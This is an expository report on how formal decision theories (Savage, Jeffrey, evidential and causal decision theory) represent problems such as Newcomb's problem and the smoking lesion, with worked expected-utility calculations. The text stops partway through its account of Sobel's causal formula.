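# How the Formalisation of a Decision Theory Fixes the Problems It Can Treat

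## What a formal decision problem contains

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what its options will lead to. An agent is anything that has beliefs and preferences and acts on them, such as a person, a company, or perhaps a computer program. Most of the subject rests on the rule that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. To apply the rule, one must first write the problem in mathematical form, and decision theorists have devised several forms. A problem that is easy to express in one form may be impossible to express in another, and two forms that can both express it may still lead to opposite choices.

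### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the ingredients of a decision problem with the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. She would rather not carry it in dry weather, but would rather have it than get wet. The acts are the things she can choose to do, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. The states are the facts outside her control on which the result depends, here rain or no rain. Each act combined with each state gives an outcome, and outcomes are what she cares about for their own sake.

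| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

The figures at the heads of the columns are credences, the walker's degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. The figures in the cells are utilities, which measure how much she values each outcome. An act's expected utility is the average of its utilities weighted by the credences. Taking the umbrella comes to 5, and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. In general,

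EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. A good deal of the trouble in decision theory comes from that subscript.

The utilities have to capture the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, as well as their order. Suppose she values being dry and encumbered at 4, getting wet at 2 and being dry and free at 8. The order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which option she should choose.

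### The formalism and the rule

The umbrella table belongs to the formalism, the mathematical objects in which someone writes the problem. Choosing an act also requires a decision rule, such as maximising expected utility or avoiding the worst case. A very cautious walker could use the same table to pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad, in which case she takes the umbrella however small the chance of rain. One formalism can therefore serve several rules. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), for instance, starts from a single graphical model of one problem and obtains three rival decision theories by performing three different operations on it.

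The separation is incomplete because a formalism also limits which rules can be stated in it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) points out that an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, is defined only when there is a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. With only probabilities, an agent can work out what to expect on learning that it has acted in a certain way, but not what the act would bring about.

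The choice of formalism determines what the agent can be uncertain about, what it supposes when it considers an act, whether it chooses single acts or whole policies, and the point in time from which it evaluates them.

The walker is uncertain only about the weather. She knows that rain without an umbrella means getting wet. If she didn't know this, the standard remedy would be to add states. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the case of a cook who has a possibly rotten egg and is also unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Each question has two possible answers, so there are four states. Savage thought this device worked fairly generally, but he noticed an awkward case: a person can be uncertain about the digits of π even though she could in principle work them out by thinking alone. Another awkward case is the agent's own choice. According to the Stanford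 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the two best-known versions of expected utility theory are Savage's, which keeps acts separate from the things the agent has beliefs about, and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's, which treats an act as one more proposition the agent can believe or doubt.

A bad argument illustrates what an agent supposes when it considers an act. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, and that she should therefore not study. She wrongly treats the states, passing and failing, as independent of her acts. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives numbers for this example. Passing is worth 1 if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't, so not studying is better whether she passes or fails.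 But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. With those credences, studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying has an expected value of −0.6.

States can be probabilistically or causally independent of an act, and the two main decision theories differ over which kind of independence is required. States are probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent performs it leaves the credences in them unchanged, and causally independent if the act has no influence on them. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by the outcomes the agent would expect on learning that it performs the act, so the credences in the states change whenever the act is evidence about them. Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by the outcomes it would bring about, and holds fixed the credences in whatever the act doesn't influence.

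Ordinary language has the same two ways of supposing something. One example is the supposition that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who treats this as a fact they have just learned will conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, kept Hitler from using the weapons, since they know he didn't. Someone who asks what would have happened if Germany had had them will probably conclude that he would have used them.

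The walker might check the forecast before she leaves, in which case she could choose a policy, such as "take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain", instead of a single act. Savage treated any such plan as one decision, which the person makes now, once and for all. She could also wait and value each act after seeing the forecast. The two procedures agree in this case because neither the weather nor the forecaster responds to her plan, but they can disagree when something in the world does.

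### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which EDT and CDT disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In this case, an agent has enormous confidence in a being's power to predict their choices. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The being has already predicted the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this, but not the prediction.

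| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) notes that authors word the story in different ways. Some details are dispensable. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the prediction could come before, during or after the choice, so long as nothing the agent does affects it.

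Everitt and colleagues formalise the problem in a way that makes the two calculations easy to compare. They treat the contents of the opaque box as a hidden state, which is a part of the world that the agent cannot see and that may be connected with both its act and the outcome. The agent initially assigns equal probability to the box being full and being empty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so the agent one-boxes with probability 0.99 given a full box and two-boxes with probability 0.99 given an empty one. Utility is proportional to money.

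An agent that follows EDT conditions on its act. By Bayes' rule, its credence that the box is full, given that it one-boxes, is

(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99,

and given that it two-boxes, 0.01. So one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and two boxes are worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. One-boxing wins by a wide margin.

An agent that follows CDT keeps its credence in a full box at 0.5 whichever act it considers, since the act can't change what is in the box. Taking one box is then worth 500,000, and taking two is worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000. (The paper's worked example mistakenly gives 500,500 for the last figure, but a table later in the same appendix gives the correct one.) The choice doesn't depend on the prior, because for any credence q in a full box, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking two is worth exactly 1,000 more.

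The two theories can disagree even when the predictor is barely better than chance. With even prior odds and accuracy p, conditioning gives an expected payoff of $1,000,000p for taking one box and $1,000 + $1,000,000(1 − p) for taking both, so an agent that conditions one-boxes whenever p is above 0.5005. Lewis gave the general form of this result. Let r be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The theories disagree if and only if the average of the agent's credences that the prediction is right given one-boxing and given two-boxing exceeds (1 + r)/2. If an extra dollar matters less to a millionaire, r is larger than 0.001 and the threshold rises slightly.

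Lewis's reliability is a credence in the prediction given the act, while the 99% in the calculation above is the probability of the act given the contents of the box. The two are equal when the prior odds are even, but they differ when the prior is lopsided. Suppose the agent begins 99.999% sure that the box is full, with everything else unchanged. Even on the supposition that it two-boxes, it remains about 99.9% sure of the million, and conditioning now favours two-boxing by about $11. "A 99% accurate predictor" is therefore an incomplete description of the problem, because the expected values depend on which probability the 99% is.

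People agree on the arithmetic of Newcomb's problem but disagree about the right choice. Those who favour one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Those who favour two reply that the million is already in the opaque box or not, and that a friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal theorists answer that one-boxers end up richer because the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

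### The smoking lesion

Evidential reasoning can look attractive in Newcomb's problem because people who follow it tend to get the million dollars. Philosophers usually pair that problem with a second one, in which the same reasoning looks much less attractive. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that some people have a lesion (in some versions a gene) that causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smokers then get cancer more often, but quitting would not protect anyone. Should someone who enjoys smoking give it up?

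Because smoking is now known to cause cancer, Everitt and colleagues prefer a version about toxoplasmosis. A parasite makes its hosts ill and attracts them to cats. Somebody hands the agent a kitten, and the agent must decide whether to pet it. Petting the kitten adds 1 to the agent's utility, and having the parasite subtracts 10. The agent's prior credence in having the parasite is 0.5. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy ones with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the agent's credence in infection is 0.8 given petting and 0.2 given not petting.

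| | Pet the kitten | Don't pet it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 | 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2 |
| CDT | 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5 |

An agent that conditions on its act doesn't pet the kitten, giving up a small pleasure to avoid bad news. This problem has the same formal structure as Newcomb's problem. In both, the act is evidence about a hidden state that it doesn't influence. Problems with this feature are called Newcomb-like.

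Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence. If the parasite makes people pet kittens, it presumably does so by making them want to. An agent that notices this urge has already learned what it can about its infection, so it learns nothing more by giving in. Suppose noticing the urge raises its credence in infection to 0.8, and the credence stays there whether or not it pets the kitten. Petting is then worth −7 and not petting −8, so EDT agrees with CDT. The defence depends on the agent being able to notice the urge, which the original story does not guarantee. It also does not change the calculations in the table above, but its proponents dispute that a realistic agent would have those credences at the moment of choice.

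### Three senses of handling a problem

That reply shows why it is too crude to ask whether a theory can handle a problem. This report uses three more precise terms. A problem is *expressible* in a theory if someone can write it in the theory's formalism, *defined* if the theory's formula gives every option a value, and *defended* if the theory's advocates stand by the resulting answer.

People can disagree even about whether a theory can express a given problem. Everitt and colleagues write that Newcomb's problem and the toxoplasmosis problem "cannot be properly formalized" in Savage's theory, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies Savage's formula to Newcomb's problem and finds that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility. The two claims are compatible. Savage's table can represent the boxes and the payoffs, but it gives each state the same probability whichever act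 is chosen, so it cannot record that the choice is evidence about the prediction. Everitt and colleagues add that one can recast either EDT or CDT in Savage's terms once the modeller has settled which probabilities to attach to each act.

A formalism can express a problem and still leave the value of an act undefined. The probability of an outcome o conditional on an act A is P(A and o) divided by P(A), which is undefined if the agent is certain that it won't do A. An agent sure to one-box therefore has no evidential value for two-boxing, even though the decision table includes that act. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring every act to have positive probability in every hidden state, which rules out a perfect predictor. A single choice doesn't need so strict a condition if the hidden states are equally likely beforehand, since each act would have probability 0.5 even if the predictor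 never erred. The condition matters if the agent can look into the box first. To evaluate two-boxing after seeing the million, the agent would have to condition on an act that has probability zero under a perfect predictor.

Finally, a theory can give a value to every option without anyone being willing to act on the result. Lewis would act on his answer and take the thousand "no matter how reliable the predictive process may be". Those who offer the tickle defence reject the −7 and −2 in the kitten table and say that the agent's credences should have been different. Everitt and colleagues calculate every value and then reject both theories, because an agent that follows CDT ends up poorer in Newcomb's problem and one that follows EDT misses out on the kitten. Their verdict depends on their view that winning is what counts in the end, and a defender of CDT such as Lewis would not accept that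 test.

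## Savage and Jeffrey: may the agent have probabilities for its own acts?

People usually have some idea beforehand of what they will choose. Someone who nearly always orders coffee expects to order it again. Savage's framework cannot express this expectation, because it gives probabilities only to facts outside the agent's control. Jeffrey's framework can, because it treats "I order coffee" as a proposition that the agent can believe to some degree, like "it is raining". The choice of framework also affects which problems a modeller can write down and how much the modeller has to settle first.

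### Savage's framework

Savage starts with a set of states and a set of consequences. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state. In his omelet example, a cook has five good eggs broken into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
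| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Each row is an act, and for Savage there is nothing more to an act than its row.

Savage laid down seven postulates for a rational agent's preferences among acts. One is that the preferences rank all the acts. Another, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same consequence in some state, that consequence makes no difference to which of them the agent prefers. Savage proved that if an agent satisfies all seven, there is exactly one probability function P over events (sets of states), together with a bounded utility function u over consequences, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. An act that yields consequence oᵢ if event Eᵢ occurs has expected utility

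Σ P(Eᵢ) · u(oᵢ).

The utilities are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Elliott (2017) points out in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that this uniqueness holds only relative to a decision rule and a choice of events and consequences, and that the same preferences may fit other representations.

Savage's theorem derives the agent's degrees of belief from her preferences rather than assuming them. *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu 2018) sets out the steps in detail. Suppose the agent must choose between two gambles, one on event E and one on event F. Each gives the better of two prizes if its event happens and the worse prize otherwise. If she prefers the gamble on E, she considers E more probable than F. Such preferences only put events in order. To get numbers, Savage assumes that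 the agent can divide the states into events as improbable as one likes, such as the possible results of a long series of coin tosses, and can compare any other event with combinations of these. Given these probabilities, her preferences between consequences and gambles on the two prizes determine her utilities.

### Acts that nobody can perform

This derivation requires the agent to have preferences about many acts that are not among her options. The omelet table contains two states and six different consequences, so there are 6² = 36 functions from states to consequences. Only three of them describe something the cook can do, but the simplest version of Savage's theory requires the cook to rank all 36.

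Some of the others are constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. The constant act for "six-egg omelet" produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu give another example, in which a traveller reaches the airport and finds the flight cancelled. The constant act for "arrive by plane" would still have the traveller arrive by plane.

*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends the requirement by arguing that one can add hypothetical options without changing the agent's preferences among the real ones. Gaifman and Liu object that the cook must not only imagine a miraculous omelet but also take it seriously enough to weigh it against ordinary breakfasts. The defence shows that the extra preferences would leave the cook's preferences among real options unchanged, but it gives no reason to think he has the extra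 ones, which Savage needs to derive the utilities.

Gaifman and Liu then prove that Savage needed only two constant acts, provided that the agent is not indifferent between them. Suppose the cook wants to find the utility of a six-egg omelet without having to imagine it in the state where the egg is rotten and the omelet is impossible. He compares "a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, the worse prize if it is rotten" with "the better prize if E happens, the worse prize if it doesn't", and varies the event E until he is indifferent. If the egg is good with probability 0.8 and he is indifferent when E has probability 0.6, the omelet's utility is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, on a scale where the worse prize has utility 0 and the better prize 1.

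They also drop Savage's assumption that any infinite sequence of events can be combined into another event. Savage thought this assumption peculiar but saw no way to avoid it. Without it, their result covers only acts with finitely many possible consequences, which they think is all such a theory needs. They still make the extravagant assumption that the agent can combine any two acts, following one if an event happens and the other if it doesn't, whether or not anyone could carry out the combination.

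### States that do not depend on the act

Savage also assumes that the agent's choice has no bearing on which state obtains. The student who reasoned that she shouldn't study violated this assumption when she took "pass" and "fail" as her states. *Lecture 3*, from a course on decision theory, says that Savage can reply that she picked the wrong states, but that his framework has no good way to express this if independence is a matter of probability. To check whether passing is probabilistically independent of studying, one would compare P(pass) with P(pass given study). Savage's P assigns no probability to studying, so the modeller has to notice the mistake without help from the formalism.

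*Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* gives a general way to repair such a table. It takes the acts and consequences as given and constructs the states from them, so that each state lists the consequence that every act would have. With *a* acts and *c* consequences, there are at most *cᵃ* states. The student has two acts, each of which can lead to a pass or a fail, so there are four states. If studying never makes her fail an exam that she would otherwise have passed, three remain. The following credences fit her 90% chance of passing if she studies and 20% chance if she doesn't.

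| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

Not studying is no longer better in every column. Studying has an expected utility of 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, and not studying has 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. The conditional credences gave the same values.

Real decisions are often harder to repair. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, discusses someone deciding whether to buy health insurance. The natural states are good health and poor health, and the natural consequences are amounts of income. But insured people may take less care of themselves, so the purchase can affect the states. Money may also be worth more to her when she is ill, whereas Savage requires a consequence to be equally desirable in every state. She could include her health in the consequences, but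 then some constant acts would give her good health in the state where her health is poor. Bradley thinks a careful description of the problem can usually meet any one of Savage's conditions, but that it is very difficult to meet them all at once. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, quotes Savage himself asking whether it is good, or even possible, to insist that "acts are without influence on events and events without influence on well-being".

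The independence of the states also explains why the agent has no credence in her own acts. Elliott draws each state as a box containing many possible worlds. An event is a collection of whole boxes. Because the states leave the choice open, every box contains some worlds in which the student studies and some in which she doesn't. No collection of whole boxes contains exactly the worlds in which she studies, so "she studies" is not an event and P assigns it no probability. In the repaired table, "she passes" isn't an event either, since in the middle column it depends on what she does. Elliott notes that dropping Savage's strict independence assumption would not solve the problem. If even one state is compatible both with performing an act and with not performing it, the act has no probability.

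### Newcomb's problem in Savage's terms

Writing Newcomb's problem in Savage's terms requires choosing the states, and two natural choices lead to opposite answers. If the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each state. Suppose instead that the states are "the prediction is right", with probability 0.99, and "the prediction is wrong", with probability 0.01. Taking one box then yields $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong, for an expected payoff of $990,000. Taking both yields $1,000 if it is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong, for an expected payoff of $11,000. Savage's postulates do not favour either set of states. The contents of the box are causally independent of the act, and the accuracy of the prediction is probabilistically independent of it because the predictor is equally reliable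 about one-boxers and two-boxers.

The recipe that repaired the student's table requires states that list what the agent would get from each act. It does not settle the matter here, because the two schools give those states different credences.

| One-boxing would yield | Two-boxing would yield | Causal credence | Evidential credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 0.98 |
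| $0 | $1,001,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $0 | $1,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

A causal theorist gives no credence to the second row, because it describes a box whose contents would change with the choice. The remaining rows then give $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. An evidential theorist wants each act to have the payoffs that the agent would expect on learning that she performs it. The last column shows one way to do this, which gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The evidential theorist needn't believe that the box reacts to the choice, because the 0.98 is chosen only to give each act the right totals. An agent with either set of credences can satisfy Savage's postulates and maximise expected utility by his formula, but the modeller has already answered the disputed question by choosing the credences.

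*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion by writing the story as a game between the agent and the predictor. In one version, the predictor's reliability fixes the probability of each prediction given the choice. In the other, the predictor sets the probability of each prediction independently of the choice. The two versions are generally incompatible. If the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent is certain to one-box, the probability that the predictor foresees one-boxing is 0.99, so the predictor can't also have set it independently at 0.5. The informal story does not specify which version it describes.

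One could instead put the causal facts into the states. *Choosing with unknown causal information* (2019) proves a version of Savage's theorem in which the agent has probabilities over causal models and choosing an act means intervening on a variable in the true model. This produces causal answers, but only because the theorem assumes that a choice is an intervention.

### Jeffrey's single algebra

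Jeffrey, whose framework rests on a theorem by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, stopped treating states, acts and consequences as different kinds of object and treated them all as propositions. Bradley points out that the old distinction depended on who was choosing anyway, since a flood is a state for someone buying a house but a consequence for someone setting environmental policy. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will, and exactly one of the available acts will be true.

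The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that the "not", "and" and "or" of any propositions in the collection also belong to it. Both the probability function P and the desirability function U apply to these same propositions, except that the impossible proposition has no desirability. The two functions are linked by an averaging condition. If A₁, A₂ and so on are incompatible ways for A to be true, and one of them must hold if A does, then

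U(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ | A) · U(Aᵢ).

The student's −0.6 for not studying is an average of this kind, taken over passing and failing. The calculation doesn't require states that are independent of whether the student studies, because the probabilities are already conditional on the act.

The averaging condition also makes the result independent of how the modeller divides up the possibilities. For any set of states of which exactly one is true,

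U(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · U(A and Sᵢ).

For two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the states "right" and "wrong" give 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000, the same sum as "full" and "empty" with the terms in a different order. The two tables that disagreed in Savage's framework now agree, and both favour taking one box. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, counts this insensitivity to how the problem is described as a merit of the evidential approach, since many causal theories still need restrictions on the states.

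Jeffrey's formula doesn't even need states. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a choice between £10 and a coin toss that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails. Nobody tosses the coin if the agent takes the £10, so "heads" and "tails" aren't suitable states. But she can still calculate the gamble's expected value, £10, by weighting each possible payoff by its probability if she accepts the gamble.

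Savage requires the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including those she does not think she can bring about. A commuter may believe she can arrive early if the traffic is light and late if it is heavy. Savage would also have her rank arriving late in light traffic and early in heavy traffic. Jeffrey does not require this, because he counts as acts only the propositions that the agent believes she can make true.

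Bolker's theorem does require the algebra to be atomless. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), which uses the framework to study agents who refine their values, explains that every proposition in such an algebra, apart from the impossible one, has a strictly more specific one. No proposition therefore describes a world completely, and a finite table like the student's is a coarse summary of propositions that can always be divided further. Atomlessness is still an idealisation, but it doesn't require the agent to take miracles seriously.

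Jeffrey's framework is often identified with EDT, but one can adopt its propositions without accepting EDT's rule for valuing acts. Bradley writes the value of an act A more generally, as the sum of P_A(S) · U(A and S) over the states S, where P_A is the probability function that goes with the act. Jeffrey set P_A(S) equal to P(S | A), and causal theorists choose a different function. One can therefore state Newcomb's problem in Jeffrey's framework without first choosing between evidential and causal decision theory, since one makes that choice later, when specifying P_A.

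### What Jeffrey gives up

Jeffrey's formula gives no value to an act of probability zero, and this can cause trouble in an ordinary decision. Suppose the student compares her options, decides to study and becomes completely certain that she will. "I don't study" now has probability zero, so she can no longer calculate that not studying would have been worse.

Jeffrey's framework also determines the agent's probabilities less precisely than Savage's does. Suppose exactly one of A and B must be true. One representation of an agent's preferences gives each a probability of 0.5, with desirability 1 for A and −1 for B, so the certain proposition "A or B" has desirability 0. Now multiply the probability of every proposition X by 1 + 0.2 U(X), where U(X) is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number. A then has probability 0.6 and desirability 0.83, and B has probability 0.4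 and desirability −1.25. The desirability of "A or B" is still 0.6 × 0.83 − 0.4 × 1.25 = 0, apart from rounding. As long as the multiplier is positive for every proposition, the new functions satisfy the averaging condition and rank all propositions as before. With −0.2 in place of 0.2, B is more probable than A, so we can't tell from the agent's preferences which she considers more likely.

Savage avoids this ambiguity because he can attach the same prize first to A and then to B and ask which arrangement the agent prefers. Jeffrey's agent ranks only propositions she considers possible, with whatever consequences she thinks they have. Savage's implausibly large collection of acts therefore serves a purpose, and Gaifman and Liu's result shows how much of it he could give up while keeping a unique probability. Elliott doesn't find Jeffrey's weaker uniqueness very troubling, since a closely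 related theorem by Bradley restores uniqueness. He is more concerned that Jeffrey's preferences are about what the agent would like to be true, whereas Savage's are about what she would choose, which makes them easier to observe and more useful to philosophers who want to explain beliefs in terms of behaviour.

### Credences in one's own acts

Spohn rejects Jeffrey's framework for a different reason. He holds that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts the agent is considering, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given that same act. The philosopher Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

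Spohn's main argument is that these probabilities make no difference to what the agent chooses. How much she likes an act depends on what she thinks would result from it and how much she would like those results. She chooses the act she likes most, whatever probability she gave to choosing it. Her probabilities for her own acts therefore can't be inferred from her choices and preferences, and Spohn thinks a decision model should include only attitudes that can be inferred from them.

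Spohn also appeals to betting. Willingness to bet on an event at given odds is a standard measure of credence in it. But if somebody offers the student a bet that she will study, she can study and collect. She will accept if the winnings are large enough to make studying her favourite option, so we can't infer from the stake how likely she thought it was. Spohn grants that people say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter", but he takes them to be expressing a credence about circumstances. They doubt that it will be warm enough, or that anyone will offer them 1,000 marks to do it.

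The ban extends further than it first appears. If the student has a credence in passing, and passing depends on studying, then her credence in studying follows by arithmetic:

P(study) = [P(pass) − P(pass | don't study)] / [P(pass | study) − P(pass | don't study)].

If an agent's credence in passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't, an overall credence of 0.62 in passing implies a credence of 0.42/0.7 = 0.6 in studying. Spohn concludes that a model without probabilities for acts can't contain unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on those acts. He prefers a model by Peter Fishburn, which gives each act its own probability distribution over consequences and includes no overall probabilities for those consequences.

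The same arithmetic applies to Newcomb's problem. If the probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing, an agent who thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty must have a credence of (0.5 − 0.01)/0.98 = 0.5 in one-boxing. The even prior in the standard causal calculation therefore implies a probability for the agent's own choice. Under Spohn's principle, she could have an unconditional credence in the contents only if she regarded them as both probabilistically and causally independent of her act, and then her choice would no longer be evidence about them. Fishburn's model leaves the choice between EDT and CDT open because it does not supply the distribution for each act.

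Elliott replies that even if credences in acts play no part in rational choice, it doesn't follow that people lack them. In Savage's theory, the desirability of a state plays no part in choice either, since the agent can't affect which state obtains, yet people prefer some states to others. Elliott expects to choose a caffeinated drink when offered one, because he usually does. He can expect this the day before, and he can be sure of what he chose the moment after. If Spohn is right, he has a credence before and after choosing, but none while he is choosing. The standard Bayesian rule for learning, which is to condition one's earlier credences on the new evidence, doesn't allow such a gap. Elliott also mentions a weaker view, which he attributes to Wlodek Rabinowicz, that the agent keeps these credences but can't use them while deliberating.

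This reply answers the claim that the credences don't exist, but it doesn't show that a decision model needs them. They might even do harm, by allowing an agent to reason "I will probably do this, so I should". *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) answers that no ban is necessary, because the probability of an act doesn't enter into the expected utility of any act in either EDT or CDT. This is true of the formulas, but in CDT the probability can still enter indirectly. If p is the agent's credence that she will one-box, her credence in a full box is 0.98p + 0.01, and CDT uses that number to calculate the expected utility of both options. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, but with other payoffs, p can change which act CDT recommends.

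*Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for the ban, including the betting argument, and suggests several theoretical uses for such credences. Liu and Price (2018), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of the dispute is about words. If a credence is by definition something that bets can measure, as in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, then an agent has no credence in an act she is still deciding on. But it is trivial to extend the definition so that she does. Spohn's betting argument depends on the narrow definition, while Elliott's drinker relies on an ordinary expectation based on his past behaviour. A modeller who uses P for what the agent expects, and not only for what she would bet on, can therefore adopt Jeffrey's algebra without refuting Spohn.

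## Three causal formulas and the cases where they part

A modeller who adopts Jeffrey's algebra still has to choose P_A, the probability function that goes with supposing an act. Causal decision theorists agree that it should reflect what the act would bring about, but they have formalised this idea in several ways. Lewis compared the versions in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981) and thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this attitude too ecumenical, and Armendt, who counts four versions, considers the differences philosophically significant. The versions agree in ordinary decisions but can disagree when an agent believes she has news about how a chance event will turn out.

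### Gibbard and Harper: what would happen

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the first version in 1978, developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to Lewis. They weight each outcome by the agent's credence in a counterfactual:

U(A) = Σ C(A □→ O) · V(O).

Here C is the agent's credence, V(O) is the value of outcome O, and "A □→ O" means "if the agent were to do A, O would result". Stalnaker counted such a conditional as true if O holds in the world most like the actual one among those where the agent does A.

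In Newcomb's problem, "If I took one box, I would get the million" is true exactly when the box is full, so the formula gives the usual causal answer of taking both boxes.

The formula works only if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* describes a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so that taking it would lose either $99 or $100. If there is no fact about how the coin would land, "she would lose $99" and "she would lose $100" are both false. The agent has no credence in either, so the formula gives the bet a value of 0, the same as declining it. The comparison also changes if we add 1,000 to every utility, which should make no difference. The value of declining rises to 1,000 while the bet stays at 0, because the weights for the bet sum to 0 instead of 1.

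In *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, Fusco argues that once we consider how an agent updates on having acted, her credence that a state would result from an act can't differ from her credence in the state given the act. If Fusco is right, the counterfactual formula doesn't separate CDT from EDT.

### Lewis: dependency hypotheses

Lewis denied that there is always a fact about what would have happened, so he built his formula on dependency hypotheses. Each hypothesis K states completely how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present act. Exactly one is true, and her act has no influence on which. The value of an act is

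U(A) = Σ C(K) · V(AK),

where V(AK) is the desirability, in Jeffrey's sense, of doing A when K is true. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis says that the box is full whatever she does, and the other says that it is empty whatever she does. When an outcome depends on chance, K specifies the chance it would have under each act. For the bad coin bet, K says that the agent would have equal chances of losing $99 and $100. If her credences match those chances, the bet is worth −$99.50.

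Lewis's formula therefore applies Jeffrey's rule within each hypothesis, where the agent averages over the outcomes using her credences conditional on the act. She weights the hypotheses themselves by her unconditional credences, so her act can't count as evidence about which of them is true.

Because of those conditional credences, the formula gives an act a value only if C(AK) is positive for every K that has positive credence. The student who is certain that she will study can't use either this formula or Jeffrey's to evaluate not studying. Lewis replied that such certainty is objectionable, since it amounts to a resolve never to change one's mind.

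The choice of hypotheses also matters because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every act would have the same value if each K stated only how well things turn out. Brian Skyrms proposed a very similar formula in which each K lists the factors outside the agent's influence.

### Sobel: conditional chances

Jordan Howard Sobel started from conditional chances, which he called tendencies. For a world v that the agent takes seriously, T_{v,A}(w) is the chance, in v, that w would be the actual world if she did A. The value of A is

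U(A) = Σ_v C(v) Σ_w T_{v,A}(w) · V(w).

The inner sum is the average value that A would have if v were the actual world. The outer sum averages this over the agent's uncertainty about which world is actual.

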